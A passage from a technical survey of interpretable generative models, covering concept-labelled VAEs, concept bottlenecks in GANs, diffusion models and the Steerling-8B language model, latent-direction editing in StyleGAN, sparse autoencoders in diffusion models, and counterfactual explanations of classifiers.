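$$\mathcal{L}_{cl} = \mathbb{E}_{q_{cl}(z|x,y)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q_{cl}(z|x,y)\,\|\,p(z|y)\big)$$

Here the prior depends on the labels, which rules out mixed units if the factors' distributions differ enough from label to label. A model trained on this objective alone could not make a diagnosis, because its encoder takes the diagnosis as an input. CLAP therefore also uses an encoder that works without the diagnosis, and trains both encoders with the same decoder, which pushes them towards the same code. The penalty $\rho$ counts the units in use, grouping each unit's effect on the image with its effect on the prediction. Without this penalty, the model used some units to generate the image and others to make the prediction, so traversals explained nothing about the diagnosis.

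Taeb and colleagues prove that the resulting model predicts as well as possible and recovers the core factors up to order and scale. The theorem assumes unlimited data without noise, a one-to-one decoder, and a simple classifier that is good enough for the task. It doesn't require knowing the number of factors, as long as the model has at least as many units as there are factors.

On three synthetic datasets, Taeb and colleagues chose two or three known factors and created binary task labels from them. CLAP classified more than 99% of images correctly, and each important unit's traversal showed one of the chosen factors. With a single task label instead of several, CLAP separated the factors less well.

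On real chest X-rays with 14 disease labels, CLAP's accuracy was 90.3%, compared with 89.8% for CCVAE, an earlier VAE that also learns from labels. Taeb and colleagues interpret two of CLAP's units as heart shape and lung shape. In CCVAE's traversals, these two changed together. Lung shape had more weight in predicting infiltration, a build-up of dense material in the lungs, than in predicting atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. This is plausible, but the changes in the traversals are subtle and the true factors are unknown. The independence assumption is doubtful here, since a patient's build could affect both the heart and the lungs.

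### Letting one concept cause another

CLAP leaves no room for a core concept that causes another, as temperature affects colour in the earlier example of the heated metal. *CausalVAE* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) adds a layer between the encoder and the decoder to represent such effects. The encoder outputs an independent noise value $\epsilon_i$ for each concept, and the layer turns these into concept values:

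$$z = A^{\top} z + \epsilon, \qquad \text{so} \qquad z = (I - A^{\top})^{-1}\epsilon$$

The entry $A_{ij}$ measures how strongly concept $i$ affects concept $j$. Suppose temperature affects colour with strength 0.8 and nothing affects temperature. Noise values of 1 for temperature and 0 for colour then give a temperature of 1 and a colour of 0.8. If a user sets the temperature to 2, the layer recomputes the colour as 1.6 before the decoder draws the metal. If the user sets the colour to 0, as paint would, the temperature stays at 1.

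Training combines a VAE bound, whose prior depends on the concept labels, with several constraints. One forbids loops in $A$, so that no concept can cause itself. Another requires $A$ to predict each concept's label from the labels of its causes, and a third requires it to predict each concept's latent units from those of its causes. One test dataset shows a pendulum, a light and a shadow, where the pendulum and light determine the shadow's length and position.

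Of the VAEs described here, CausalVAE comes closest to the causal consistency that Marconato and colleagues require, but it needs labels for every concept in the graph. It also learns the graph's arrows from ordinary labelled images, without interventions. Correlations in such data often fit several causal graphs, so the learned graph may be wrong.

### Concept bottleneck generative models

A VAE's code is a natural place for labels, but internal layers of GANs and diffusion models could also carry them. In *Concept Bottleneck Generative Models*, Ismail, Adebayo and colleagues (2024) insert a concept layer into the middle of the generator in GANs, VAEs and diffusion models. The part before the concept layer turns noise into features, the layer turns those features into concepts, and the part after it turns the concepts into an image.

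In the concept bottleneck classifiers of Koh and colleagues, each concept is a single number. Here each concept is a vector, which leaves room for detail such as the kind of smile. For a yes-or-no concept, the layer computes one vector for "present", one for "absent" and a probability $p_i$, and passes on the weighted average

$$w_i = p_i\,w_i^{+} + (1-p_i)\,w_i^{-}$$

A user who wants a smile sets $p_i$ to 1, and the rest of the generator draws the face from the changed vector. Since no list of concepts covers everything in a photograph, the layer also has an unknown channel, a vector $w_u$ without labels for the background, the lighting and whatever else the list omits. Training minimises

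$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{gen}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{concept}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{orth}}$$

The generative loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{gen}}$ is whatever loss the GAN, VAE or diffusion model normally uses. The concept loss compares the predicted concepts with the labels. Without the orthogonality loss, the generator could produce the smile from the unknown channel and ignore the labelled one, so editing the label would do nothing. *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* (2024) describes this loss as minimising the cosine similarity between the known and unknown vectors, which is zero when they are perpendicular.

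Perpendicular vectors can still carry the same information. Suppose $s$ is +1 for a smile and −1 otherwise, the known vector is $(s, 0)$, and the unknown vector is $(0, s)$. They are perpendicular for every face, yet either one is enough to tell whether the face is smiling. The loss discourages the simplest kind of copying, but only testing the edits can show whether the generator uses the labelled channel.

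The same design works for other kinds of data. *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* applies it to protein sequences, where concepts can be measured quantities, and leaves missing values out of the concept loss. *Interpretable and Steerable Molecular Graph Generation using Concept Bottlenecks* (2026) extends it to molecules.

### Adding a bottleneck to a trained generator

Ismail and colleagues' method requires labelled real images and a generator trained from scratch. Kulkarni, Yan and colleagues (2025) avoid both requirements in *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks*. They split a trained generator into an early part $g_1$ and a late part $g_2$, freeze both parts, and insert a small autoencoder between them. Its encoder $E$ turns the features $w = g_1(z)$ into concept scores and a free vector of 40 numbers, and its decoder $D$ turns these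 back into features for $g_2$.

The labels come from another model. For each generated image, a classifier, or the image-and-text model CLIP given only the concept names, decides which concepts are present. Training then pursues three goals:

- The rebuilt features, and the image that $g_2$ makes from them, should match the originals.
- The concept scores should agree with the classifier's labels.
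- After a random change to one concept, the classifier should find the new concept in the new image and the old values of all the others. The encoder should read the same concepts from the changed features.

The last goal trains the decoder to respond to edits, which reconstruction alone would not do. It also discourages the free vector from storing a known concept, because that vector stays fixed during edits.

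Each yes-or-no concept has a score for "present" and a score for "absent", and a user edits it by swapping them. This keeps the values in a range that the decoder knows. Kulkarni and colleagues also tried leaving the concept scores alone and searching for a small change $\delta$ to the features that makes the encoder report the desired concepts $c^*$:

$$w^* = w + \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\big[-\mathcal{L}_c\big(E(w+\delta),\, c^*\big)\big]$$

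The bound $\epsilon$ limits the change in each feature, which keeps the new image similar to the old one. Because this search never uses $D$, they also built a "concept controller" with only an encoder. The table gives their main comparison. Steerability is the share of edits that succeed, and FID measures image quality (lower is better).

| Method | Steerability | FID | Training time, StyleGAN2 | Training time, diffusion model |
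|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ismail and colleagues' bottleneck | 25.6% | 9.10 | 50 GPU-hours | 240 GPU-hours |
| Inserted autoencoder | 47.3% | 9.52 | 14 GPU-hours | 29.5 GPU-hours |
| Concept controller | 51.1% | 7.65 | 6 GPU-hours | 8.3 GPU-hours |

The large savings make the method usable with generators that few people could afford to retrain, but about half of the edits still fail. The meaning of "smiling" also depends on the labelling model's outputs, including its mistakes. The concept controller does best on most of these measures because it does not also have to provide an explanation of the generator's output. Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge that the controller is not part of the generator. It can steer an image, but the generator does not compute the image from the controller's concepts.

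### Steerling-8B and its library of concepts

The image models in this section have at most a few dozen concepts, whereas Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, has 33,732 named concepts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Guide Labs built the model. Ismail and Adebayo, who introduced concept bottleneck generative models, co-wrote the paper. Guide Labs offers the model through a product called Clarity, so it has a commercial interest in the approach. All the results given here come from the company's own tests.

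Madsen and colleagues built an annotation pipeline called Atlas to label more than a trillion words, far too many to label by hand. They split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages and had a language model, Mistral Small, write tags for each one, which produced 14 million different tags. They grouped these into 80,000 clusters, discarded about 17,000 incoherent ones, had Mistral Small name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. Most of the resulting labels are topics, but about 130 cover tone, demographic references and categories relevant to AI alignment. They then trained a smaller model to assign the labels and used it to annotate about 11 billion passages.

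Mistral Small also rated the quality of the labels from 1 to 5. Its own tags scored 3.62 on average, but the smaller model's labels for new passages scored only 2.94. Madsen and colleagues count any score of at least 2 as a success, although 2 means a weak or tangential connection. On small samples, human ratings were about 0.4 points higher than Mistral Small's, so its scores do not seem inflated. Still, Steerling-8B learned from these labels, and many of them fit their passages only loosely.

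### The human study

A language model can give a fluent name to a meaningless cluster, so Madsen and colleagues also tested the names on people. For each of 100 concepts, they listed the words that are unusually common in passages with that label, ranked by

$$\text{lift}(w,c) = \frac{P(w \mid c)}{P(w)}$$

A word that makes up 1% of the words in those passages but 0.01% overall has a lift of 100. Nine people saw only these lists, named each one and rated how clearly its words formed a single concept. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of cases, a borderline one in 27% and an incoherent list in 17%.

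Eight people then rated how well names fitted the lists for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where each name came from. The names included wrong ones, which belonged to similar concepts.

| Name | Average fit (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Atlas name | 3.98 |
| Name written by another participant | 3.50 |
| Name of a concept with a similar label | 2.72 |
| Name of a nearby concept in the subject classification | 2.08 |

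The Atlas names therefore describe the word lists at least as well as people's own names do. This is good evidence that the naming procedure works, though the sample covers only about 0.1% of the library. The word lists come from the annotated text, so the result is not evidence about Steerling-8B itself. For example, it doesn't show whether the model's "football" variable responds to football and nothing else.

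### How the concept module works

Steerling-8B is a diffusion model for text. It starts with a block of 64 masked positions and fills them in over several steps. Its vocabulary consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the network computes a hidden state $h$ of 4,096 numbers, and the output layer gives every token $y$ a score $\ell_y = h^\top W_y$, where $W_y$ is a vector that belongs to the token. Guide Labs' concept module sits just before the output layer and writes the hidden state as a sum:

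$$h = \sum_{i} k_i K_i + \sum_{j} u_j U_j + \varepsilon$$

Each named concept $i$ has a learned vector $K_i$ and an activation $k_i$ between 0 and 1, which the module computes from $h$. There are also 101,196 unnamed concepts, with vectors $U_j$ and activations $u_j$, for patterns that the library misses. The residual $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains. Because the output layer is linear, each score splits in the same way:

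$$\ell_y = \sum_i k_i\, K_i^\top W_y + \sum_j u_j\, U_j^\top W_y + \varepsilon^\top W_y$$

For example, the token "goal" might have a score of 6.0, with 2.5 from "football", 1.0 from "match reports", 1.8 from unnamed concepts and 0.7 from the residual. The final model uses at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts at each position, which keeps the list of contributions short enough to read.

The decomposition is exact because the residual is defined as the difference between $h$ and the concepts' contributions, so the sum would be correct even if the activations were random. The output layer also still receives all of $h$, whereas in Koh and colleagues' classifier it receives only the concepts. Whether Steerling-8B's decomposition explains anything depends on how small the residual is and on whether the activations track the concepts they are named after, and only training can ensure either.

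The module also differs from a classical latent variable model in having no prior from which to sample concepts and then generate a text. The model computes the activations separately for each position from the text it has so far, so a document has no single code. A user can't make a clean traversal of a whole text, because changing one concept leads to different tokens, and these change the activations of every concept at later positions. Steerling-8B is closer to a concept bottleneck classifier that runs again for every token, with the vocabulary as its classes.

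### Training the concepts

Madsen and colleagues train the network and the module together with four losses, which have equal weight:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{concept}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{indep}}$$

The language loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$ rewards correct guesses at the masked tokens. The concept loss compares the named activations with the Atlas labels. A label applies to a passage without saying which words express it, so the loss uses the probability that the concept is active in at least one masked position:

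$$k_c^{\text{passage}} = 1 - \prod_t (1 - k_{c,t})$$

Two positions with activations of 0.5 give the passage a probability of 0.75. The reconstruction loss trains the unnamed concepts to capture what the named ones do not, which shrinks the residual.

The independence loss penalises covariance between the named and unnamed contributions. It would penalise the copied smile in the earlier example, which the orthogonality loss does not. But covariance measures only linear dependence. In the coloured shapes, if shape and colour are both named, an unnamed "match" unit has zero covariance with each of them, although shape and colour together determine it.

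During the main training run, Madsen and colleagues often replaced the predicted activations with the true labels before the output layer, to discourage leakage. They did this less often over time and stopped in a later phase, because true labels are not available when the model writes new text. They also removed random parts of the residual during training to keep the model from relying on it too heavily.

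The final concept loss of 0.002 is low but hard to interpret. The annotating model assigned about eight labels per passage in its own test. If that is typical, a predictor that ignored the text and gave every concept the same small probability would score about 0.0023. In a more informative test, a language model rated how well the tokens that each concept's vector promotes most fit the concept's name. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5, although no loss directly trains the model to make these tokens fit.

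### What the residual leaves unexplained

Madsen and colleagues measure the share of a prediction that comes from concepts by adding the sizes of the named and unnamed contributions and dividing by the total including the residual. This share averaged 0.876 for the base model and 0.893 after instruction tuning, which trains the model to follow requests, leaving roughly 12% and 11% for the residual.

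These figures overstate how much a person can understand, because they include the concepts without names. In the "goal" example, the share would be $(3.5 + 1.8)/6.0$, or 88%, but the named concepts contribute only 58%. Madsen and colleagues give no separate average for the named concepts.

Removing the residual entirely would raise the measure to 100%, but Guide Labs kept it because removing it made a smaller model less accurate. Without the residual, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of how a text continues, fell from about 36% to 31% (guessing gives 25%).

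The separation between named and unnamed concepts was also unstable. The independence loss rose sharply in the last third of the main training run and ended at 1.91. A further training phase reduced it to 1.55, but instruction tuning raised it to 2.86, so the two groups overlap more in the finished model than in the base model.

### Steering the text

To steer Steerling-8B towards a concept, a user adds the concept's vector, scaled to a chosen strength, to the hidden states at the masked positions. The user does this at every layer from a certain depth onwards, before the concept module. To suppress a concept, the user subtracts the vector and also lowers the scores of the tokens it promotes. The decomposition of the scores does not predict the full effect of such an edit, because later layers can transform the added vector.

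Steering worked poorly after the main training run. About a third of the concepts never became active, however strong the injection, because training had not included any injected vectors. Madsen and colleagues therefore included four short steering phases in the next stage of training. These phases rewarded the model for activating the injected concept and for raising the probability of words that express it.

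In a test of steering on 72 randomly chosen concepts, a language model gave each text two scores from 0 to 2, one for the presence of the concept and one for the quality of the writing. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either score is low.

| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main run, no steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Main run, concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
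| Main run, steering | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| After steering phases, steering | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering expresses the concept more strongly than a prompt does, but the text reads worse. Even after the extra training, steering's combined score only equals that of a simple prompt with the earlier model. For most everyday purposes, a prompt would work as well. Steering may be more useful for suppressing a concept, which these figures do not cover.

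### Whether the cost grows with scale

Many researchers expect interpretable models to fall further behind as models grow. To test this, Madsen and colleagues trained ordinary left-to-right language models and diffusion models of various sizes, with and without the concept module. For each kind, they fitted the prediction loss as a function of the number of parameters $P$ and training tokens $D$:

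$$\text{loss} \approx L_\infty + a\,P^{-\alpha} + b\,D^{-\beta}$$

The constant $L_\infty$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. Madsen and colleagues also fitted the best loss at each computing budget as a power of that budget. With the module, the exponent changed from −0.060 to −0.070 for left-to-right models and from −0.053 to −0.072 for diffusion models. They conclude that the module imposes a small penalty that stays fixed with scale.

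Madsen and colleagues attribute the steeper exponents to the fixed size of the concept library. Because the library is the same size in every model, the module makes up about 89% of the smallest model's parameters but only 4% of Steerling-8B's. This makes the smallest models unusually weak, so models with concepts appear to improve faster.

The experiments also cover a narrower range than the paper's "three orders of magnitude". The listed compute budgets run from $6 \times 10^{18}$ to about $3 \times 10^{20}$ operations, a factor of roughly 50. Steerling-8B used $7.6 \times 10^{22}$, far above this range. Its loss was 2.72, close to but somewhat higher than the predicted 2.61. Guide Labs reports no 8-billion-parameter model without the module, so there is no direct measurement of how much the module worsens performance at that size.

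In the small-scale experiments, all four measures of interpretability improved with more computing power. Larger models were better at separating named from unnamed concepts, while more training data mainly improved the match between a concept's name and its tokens. This is the paper's most encouraging result, because it suggests that size alone need not make such a model harder to interpret. It is weaker evidence about what happens within a single long run, where the independence loss rose late in training.

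### Performance against other models

Madsen and colleagues compare Steerling-8B with open models of similar size, which they say were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The table shows average scores on seven tests for the base models and on six tests, some of them different, for the instruction-tuned versions.

| Model | Base model | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
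| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not compared |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The base model is about 6 points below the average of its peers, or 11% in relative terms, which fits the paper's description of "approximately 10%". After instruction tuning, the gap grows to about 12 points, or 26%. LLaDA, the closest comparison because it is also a diffusion model of the same size, leads by 10 points before instruction tuning and 21 after. The peers date from 2023 to early 2025, so matching them would not make a model competitive today.

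The gap is probably due in part to less computing power and in part to the training data, which contained little mathematics and code during the main run. On a test of school mathematics, for example, the base model's score rose from 14% to 44% after further training on more suitable data. Because these models differ from Steerling-8B in many ways, the comparison cannot show how much the concept module itself reduces performance.

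## Finding meaningful directions in a generator already trained

Most image generators come without named units, and few people can afford to retrain a large one to add them. Several methods therefore leave the generator unchanged and search its latent space or internal activations for directions that change one nameable property. The first of these methods worked on GANs. Diffusion models have since largely replaced GANs, so the GAN results are mostly of historical interest, but later work uses much the same techniques.

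### From random faces to an edited one

Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *InterFaceGAN*, studied two GANs that generate faces, StyleGAN and the older PGGAN. They found a direction for age in five steps:

1. They drew 500,000 random codes and generated a face from each.
2. A separate network, trained on labelled photographs of celebrities, scored every face for age.
3. They kept the codes of the 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000 lowest-scoring faces, because the scores of ambiguous faces are unreliable.
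4. They fitted a linear classifier to 70% of these codes, which gives a flat boundary between "old" and "young".
5. They took the vector $n$ of length 1 that is perpendicular to the boundary and points to the "old" side.

To make a face older, the generator produces a new image from $z + \alpha n$, where $z$ is the face's code, $n$ is the direction for age, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. Editing a real photograph requires finding its code first. Searching for the code took about three minutes per image, while a trained encoder took less than a tenth of a second but lost more detail.

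For PGGAN, the boundaries for all five attributes tested (pose, smile, age, gender and glasses) correctly classified more than 95% of the held-out codes, which were all clear cases. Accuracy on the other 480,000 codes was above 75%.

To measure unwanted changes, Shen and colleagues edited 2,000 faces and scored them again. In PGGAN, moving along the age direction raised the age score by 0.50, but also raised the "male" score by 0.35 and the glasses score by 0.08. They also used a face recognition network to measure how much the person's identity changed, on a scale from 0 to 1. Age edits changed it by 0.53 in PGGAN and by 0.28 in StyleGAN's intermediate code, described below.

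### Why two attributes share a direction

The side effects reflect the training photographs, in which older people are more often men and more often wear glasses. The coloured shapes show how strong this effect can be. Suppose a GAN has learned to reproduce the collection, and flat boundaries through the centre of its normally distributed code separate squares from circles and red from blue. The two boundaries must agree on 90% of codes, giving a red square or a blue circle, and disagree on the other 10%. The share of codes on which two such boundaries disagree equals the angle between their perpendiculars divided by 180 degrees, so the angle here is 18 degrees and its cosine is 0.95. A step in the "square" direction therefore changes the colour value by 95% as much as the shape value.

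Shen and colleagues correct for this by removing the shared part. If $n_1$ is the direction to use and $n_2$ the one to leave alone, the new direction is

$$n_1 - (n_1^\top n_2)\,n_2$$

In the example, moving along this direction changes the shape value and leaves the colour value fixed. But each step changes the shape value only 0.31 times as much as before, so the code has to move about three times as far for the same change. Long moves are risky because they can take the code into regions rarely sampled in training. Shen and colleagues found that when a code moved too far from the boundary, the face no longer looked like the same person.

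StyleGAN first converts $z$ into an intermediate code $w$ of 512 numbers, whose distribution is learned and need not be normal. In the space of $w$, almost all the boundaries were perpendicular to one another, so the correction had almost nothing to remove. Making a face older still sometimes added glasses, which shows that perpendicular directions do not guarantee separate effects.

### Principal components and style channels

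Shen and colleagues need a scoring network for every attribute, so they can find only properties that somebody has already labelled. In *GANSpace*, Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020) find directions first and name them afterwards. For StyleGAN, they compute $w$ for many random codes and use PCA to find the principal components, the directions of greatest variation. A user then moves a slider for each component, sees how the image changes and names the component.

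The components often mix properties. In a model of faces, the second one changed both head rotation and gender. Because StyleGAN feeds $w$ separately into each layer of the generator, the component could be applied to only the first three, which gave a fairly pure rotation. Other edits still mixed properties, as when making a car sportier also put it on an open road, or turning a dog's head often opened its mouth. The "wrinkles" edit aged adults but had no significant effect on a child's face, so even a direction with a fitting name may work only for some images. Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan (2023), in *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization*, confirmed that such edits can be highly entangled, and separated properties better with independent component analysis.

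Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020), in *StyleSpace Analysis*, studied the style channels of StyleGAN2, the next version of the model. Style channels are numbers that each layer computes from $w$, and each one controls the strength of one feature map, a grid of activations in that layer. A generator of large images has 9,088 channels. Using 31 facial attributes scored by classifiers, they measured a DCI disentanglement of 0.31 for $z$, 0.54 for $w$ and 0.75 for the style channels.

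To find the channel for grey hair, a user supplies 10 to 30 images of grey-haired people. For each channel $u$, the method computes how far each image's value lies from the average over all generated images, in standard deviations. It then ranks channels by

$$\theta_u = \frac{|\mu_u|}{\sigma_u}$$

where $\mu_u$ and $\sigma_u$ are the mean and standard deviation of these distances over the examples. A channel ranks high if grey-haired people have unusual values that are also similar to each other. (StylEx, a later method, uses style channels to explain a classifier.)

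Wu and colleagues also proposed attribute dependency, a measure of unwanted changes. They edit an image until a classifier's score for the target attribute has changed by a set amount, then average the changes in the scores for all other attributes, each divided by that score's usual spread. For gender, grey hair and lipstick, single channels had lower attribute dependency than the directions from InterFaceGAN and GANSpace. Like the re-scoring test of Shen and colleagues, this measure misses any change for which there is no classifier.

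However, only 16 of the 26 attributes tested had a channel of their own. The other ten included "young", "chubby" and "high cheekbones". Grey hair is a narrow visual property, whereas looking young involves skin, hair and the shape of the face, so unsurprisingly no single channel controls it.

### The same recipe in a classifier

Researchers find a concept vector in a classifier the same way Shen and colleagues find a direction for age in a generator. They record a layer's activations for examples with and without the concept, fit a linear boundary between the two groups, and take the vector perpendicular to it.

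Adding the vector to a generator's code produces an image that a person can inspect, while adding it to a classifier's activations produces only a new score. In the coloured-shapes example, the "square" direction turns typical blue circles into red squares, which shows that the direction also changes colour. A vector fitted in a classifier could just as easily include colour, but the score alone would not reveal it. However, the image is evidence only about the generator, and another model given the same shapes may respond to different features.

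These methods also weaken the contrast that Yeh and colleagues drew in 2022, when they tied meaningful latent variables to specially designed generative models. Nobody designed PGGAN or StyleGAN to have a unit for age, and researchers search for one only after training. The search still requires a generator, and StyleSpace requires a particular architecture.

### Directions in diffusion models

A diffusion model has no short code to search, but we can search the activations of the network that removes the noise. In Stable Diffusion and many other models, this network is a U-Net, which reduces the image to a coarse grid and then enlarges it. The activations at the coarsest level are called the bottleneck. Adding a vector to them during generation changes the image, much as moving a GAN's code does. We can again find these vectors using linear boundaries or principal components.

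One can also change the noisy image itself. Zhu, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *LatentExplainer*, traverse a direction $v$ with the rule

$$\tilde z = z + \gamma\,\big[\mathcal{G}(z+v) - \mathcal{G}(z)\big]$$

where $z$ is the noisy image or its compressed version, and $\mathcal{G}$ is the diffusion network. The difference in brackets is the network's response to a small push along $v$, and $\gamma$ sets how much of that response to add. Repeating this with several values of $\gamma$ gives a traversal.

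Much recent work uses sparse autoencoders instead. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation vector $x$ as a combination of a few entries from a long list of learned directions:

$$h = S\big(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,h + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training makes $\hat x$ close to $x$, while $S$ sets most entries of $h$ to zero. Each entry of $h$ is called a feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its direction. $h$ can be much longer than $x$, since only a few features are active at a time. Researchers developed the method largely on language models. A feature has no name at first, so people name it by looking at the image regions where it is most active.

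Methods for current generators do more than produce a single list of features. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) adapts sparse autoencoders to the many steps of diffusion. *DifFRACT* (2026) extends circuit tracing from language models to image transformers such as FLUX.1. Circuit tracing follows how features in one layer influence those in later layers.

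### Choosing a feature by its effect

Turning up a feature that is active on red dresses does not necessarily make a dress red. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *D-Scope* on diffusion transformers, which represent an image as a grid of patches. They trained 150 sparse autoencoders on two generators, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt.

To find a feature for "red dress", one method starts by collecting the 64 image patches that most activate each feature, with each patch taken from a different image. It converts the patches to vectors with SigLIP 2, a model that represents images and text in one space, and averages them to get a single vector per feature. The simplest search picks the feature whose vector best matches the text "red dress", but it may find a feature for dresses in general. A contrastive search instead looks for the best match to the vector for "red dress" minus the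 vector for "dress". To edit an image, the method adds the chosen feature's direction to the activations inside the outline of the dress and generates the image again from the same noise and prompt.

On 1,000 test cases, contrastive search beat the simple search for every autoencoder. As a reference, Xu and colleagues used the full difference in activations between the original image and one generated from a prompt describing the edited scene. A single feature found by contrastive search achieved on average 79% of the reference's gain on SANA-Sprint and 69% on Nitro. These figures are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers used SigLIP 2 both to choose the feature and to score the result, and kept the best-scoring strength for each image.

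The results for unwanted changes were less encouraging. With contrastive search on SANA-Sprint, all 15 autoencoders changed the target less than the reference did but altered the area outside the outline more. On Nitro, they altered that area less than the reference did. Xu and colleagues suggest that the patches show what activates a feature, while the side effects depend on what its direction adds to the network, so even good evidence of what activates a feature may be little help in predicting its side effects.

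Accurate reconstruction doesn't show that an autoencoder's features are useful, either. One autoencoder explained 99.97% of the variance in its layer's activations while using only 1.5% of its features.

### Causal minimality and hierarchies of concepts

Sparse autoencoders often find features that people can name, but this does not show that the features are the true factors of the data. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025) try to supply an identifiability theorem based on causal minimality, the principle that the true causal model is the simplest one that explains the data.

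One approach assumes that concepts form levels, with details such as wheels at the bottom and whole objects such as bicycles above them. Unusually, the causal arrows run from the parts to the whole. A bicycle exists because wheels, a frame and handlebars are arranged in a certain way, so choosing "bicycle" selects suitable combinations of parts. This explains why the parts of a bicycle depend on one another, without requiring an arrow between every pair.

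The theorem has four conditions:

- The image contains enough information to recover the concepts at every level.
- The probability distributions are smooth.
- Each whole varies enough to affect its parts in different ways. A whole with $n$ parts needs at least $n + 1$ such values.
- For every part, there is a group of wholes that have only that part in common.

The last condition is minimality. Suppose cars have wheels and doors, bicycles have wheels and handlebars, and houses have doors and roofs. Wheels are the only part that cars and bicycles share, and doors are the only part that cars and houses share, so both meet the condition. Handlebars do not, because only bicycles have them, and bicycles also have wheels. In the paper's example, a model that always sees knights and horses together learns them as one concept.

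The theorem applies when the true process meets these conditions and a learned model produces the same distribution of images without giving any concept more parts than it really has. Each learned concept then matches one true concept, up to reordering and an invertible function. The proof begins with the text prompt, which plays the role of the auxiliary variable in iVAE. Each word identifies the group of top-level concepts connected to it, and overlaps between groups isolate single concepts. The same steps are then applied to the next level down, with these concepts in place of the words.

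To apply this to Stable Diffusion 1.4, Kong and colleagues treated features from the noisy, early steps as high-level concepts and features from later steps as details. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 5,120 features at each of three steps, allowing only ten to be active at a time. They then used a standard causal discovery algorithm to link the features according to which ones occur together. In one resulting graph, a feature for a cat's whole face connects to features for its eyes and mouth, and changing the eye feature leaves the rest of the face intact.

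Switching off the most active feature changed the image far more at the early step (0.220 on a measure of perceptual difference) than at the middle (0.020) or late step (0.002). This fits the hierarchy but is weak evidence for it, because later steps build on an early change and can enlarge it.

A better test varied the sparsity, which is how many features can be active at once. On 100 images of pandas, the middle-level features overlapped least and covered the most of the image with ten active features, compared with four or 100. However, the theorem limits how many parts each concept has, not how many features are active, so it motivates the method but does not guarantee these results.

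The features are still useful for removing concepts. Suppressing one for nudity reduced the share of flagged images from 98.7% to 0.66% on a set of prompts designed to get past safeguards, and hardly affected ordinary images. The same approach reduced the share from 27% to 3% on Flux.1-Schnell, a newer transformer model. On one benchmark, 2.1% of images still contained nudity, compared with 0.7% for the best competing method, although the paper reports the best results on all its benchmarks. Removing a concept also does not show that the feature is identifiable, since several competing methods do it without a theory of identifiability.

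### Naming a unit automatically

Directions found by any method still need names. Zhu and colleagues use a multimodal language model, which accepts images as well as text, to name them. For a VAE, they make a row of five images by moving one unit from −3 to 3 in steps of 1.5. They make a second row the same way, but with another unit set to a different value. They then show both rows to a model such as GPT-4o and ask it to describe the pattern of change in one sentence.

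The prompt also includes what the generator's design implies about its units. For a disentangled model, it states that both rows show the same change despite other variations. The language model answers several times, and the method measures the answers' average similarity. If this is at least 0.26, the method keeps the answer closest to the others. Otherwise, it reports "No clear explanation".

Zhu and colleagues compared the generated descriptions with those three people wrote for the same images. On faces from a β-TCVAE, GPT-4o alone scored 37 out of 100 on a measure of shared word sequences, and the full method scored 56. Without the statement about the generator's design, the score was 33.

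This dependence on the statement is a weakness as well as a strength, because the statement can be false. For example, the earlier code for the coloured shapes has a colour unit and a "match" unit. Raising the match unit turns a circle into a square when the colour unit is set to red, but a square into a circle when it is set to blue. Both rows show a change of shape, so a language model could reasonably call the match unit "shape". A user who then raises it to get squares will get circles whenever the colour is blue.

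For Stable Diffusion, the prompt also mentions the property that the image was generated to show. In one example this was "young appearance", and the explanations of all three directions referred to youth. These explanations may be correct, but the prompt had already suggested youth.

Agreement between a language model's answers does not show that they are correct, since the model can make the same mistake every time. Zhu and colleagues report that GPT-4o had trouble with fine facial features, positions and orientations. They also chose the similarity threshold to match human judgements on the same datasets they used for evaluation, so it may work less well on other datasets. For one unit, the answers agreed well, with a similarity of 0.63, but the description combined two properties, lighter complexion and lighter hair colour.

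## Explaining a classifier by changing a latent code

A generator whose latent units or directions can be usefully named can help explain a separate classifier. A person encodes an image, changes one latent unit, decodes the result and gives the new image to the classifier. If the classifier's score changes, something that changed in the image affects the score. The classifier can be a general neural network, because the procedure needs only its outputs and, in some methods, its gradients.

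The edited image is a counterfactual explanation, which shows how the input would have to differ for the classifier to give another answer. Heat maps, a more common kind of explanation, highlight the pixels that influenced a decision. *Explaining in Style* (2021), a paper from Google, argues that heat maps work poorly for properties without a particular location, such as size or colour. Heat maps also don't show how a region would have to change.

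### The effects of shape and colour

The causal concept effect (CaCE) of Goyal and colleagues turns this procedure into a number. It is the average output after adding the concept to every image, minus the average after removing it. In the collection of coloured shapes, 90% of the squares are red and 10% are blue, so the classifier's average output for squares is

$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$$

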